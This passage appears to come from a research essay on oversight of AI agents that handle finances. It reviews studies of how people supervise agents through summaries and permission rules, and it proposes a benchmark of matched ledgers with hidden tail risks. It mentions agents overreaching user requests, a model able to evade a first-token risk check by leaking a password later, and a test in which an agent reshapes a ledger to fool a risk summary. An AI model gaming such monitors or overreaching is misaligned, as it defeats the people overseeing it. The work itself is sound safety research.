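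The risk score covered only the first token of each reply, so a model could have learned to start harmlessly and leak the password later. They also checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password 388 times, and the trained version never did. A tester could run a similar check on an agent under an ES limit by calculating its loss in a market crash that wasn't used to set the limit.

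### What happens when people see a summary

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people oversee AI agents better with a concentration index, VaR or ES. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 test other ways of condensing an agent's activity, and their results are mostly discouraging.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer with the new display than with the old one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the added confidence gives designers of risk summaries a reason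 for caution.

In an earlier part of the research, participants were worst at finding errors when they used a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. One participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two.

Giving people fewer decisions may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

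The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but it blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. Most of its rules (114 of 140) required the agent to ask each time, and people had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. A summary used as an alarm could have the same weakness, since it only helps if people decide well after it alerts them.

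People's confidence is a poor measure of whether a summary works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. People's opinions of a display can also mislead. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found, in an experiment with 2,610 people, that explicit warnings changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them.

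*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that, in research on other automated systems, showing operators more about how a system works tends to improve their performance, although some displays add mental effort and the effects vary between tasks.

An experiment would randomly assign overseers to see either a ledger alone or a ledger with a summary. The researchers would count both the dangerous agents that overseers left running and the safe ones they stopped, because an overseer who stops every agent never misses a dangerous one. A third group could receive an accurate summary that leaves out a rare large loss. If this group did worse than the overseers with only the ledger, the summary would be harming their oversight by reassuring them.

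The experiment would have to be much larger than most of these studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct decisions, it would need about 350 independent decisions in each group. A firm could also test its own overseers during normal work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests adding artificial failures and replays of near misses to the actions that people review, then measuring how many they catch.

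### A proposed benchmark of matched ledgers

The following benchmark is a proposal, not an existing test. It would consist of pairs of ledgers with equal indices but different tail exposures, which the designer has planted. In this example, both agents hold ten positions of equal size and sell options, but only the first has bought protection against a crash:

| | Protected agent | Unprotected agent |
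|---|---|---|
| Result on 99% of days | +$200 | +$200 |
| Result on the other 1% | −$10,000 | Usually −$5,000, but −$505,000 once in 10,000 days |
| Average daily profit | $98 | $98 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99% VaR | −$200 (a gain) | −$200 (a gain) |
| 99% ES | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Largest daily loss | $10,000 | $505,000 |

If the firm has $100,000, only the unprotected agent could ruin it in a day. The designer can make the rare loss n as large as they like, as in the portfolios that Kou and Peng constructed. The ES stays at $10,000 if the share of bad days with the rare loss is:

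5,000 / (n − 5,000)

Someone given only the HHI, VaR and ES could only guess between these two agents. Past results would rarely help, since the $505,000 loss has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 days. Telling the agents apart would require a figure calculated from the positions themselves, such as the worst reachable loss.

Other pairs could cover different kinds of hidden exposure:

- ten tokens from ten issuers, and ten from the same issuer;
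- the same number of database commands with and without a working backup;
- two fleets with equal spending, one of which depends on a single supplier.

The benchmark also needs control pairs, such as a holding recorded as one entry and the same holding split across four. The exposure is the same in both, so a good summary should give them the same score.

The designer knows the true exposures, so the same ledgers could support all four tests. The prediction test would use a simulator to draw future days and score the forecasts. The separation test would measure the share of pairs in which the summary ranks the more dangerous ledger higher. With 100 independent pairs, random ranking would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time. In the resistance test, an agent would rearrange a ledger to lower the summary's risk score while keeping its profit, and the designer would recalculate the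 true exposure. In the decision test, overseers would judge the ledgers with and without the summary.

Builders would soon learn to recognise published pairs, so the designer should keep some types of pair secret and replace them regularly. Variations on one type should count as a single pair when calculating whether a score could be due to chance. The pairs can also include only dangers the designer has thought of, and because they are meant to defeat common indices, the scores would understate how well those indices work on ordinary ledgers. The benchmark should therefore report a separate score for a random sample of real ledgers, using losses that occurred after the summary was calculated.
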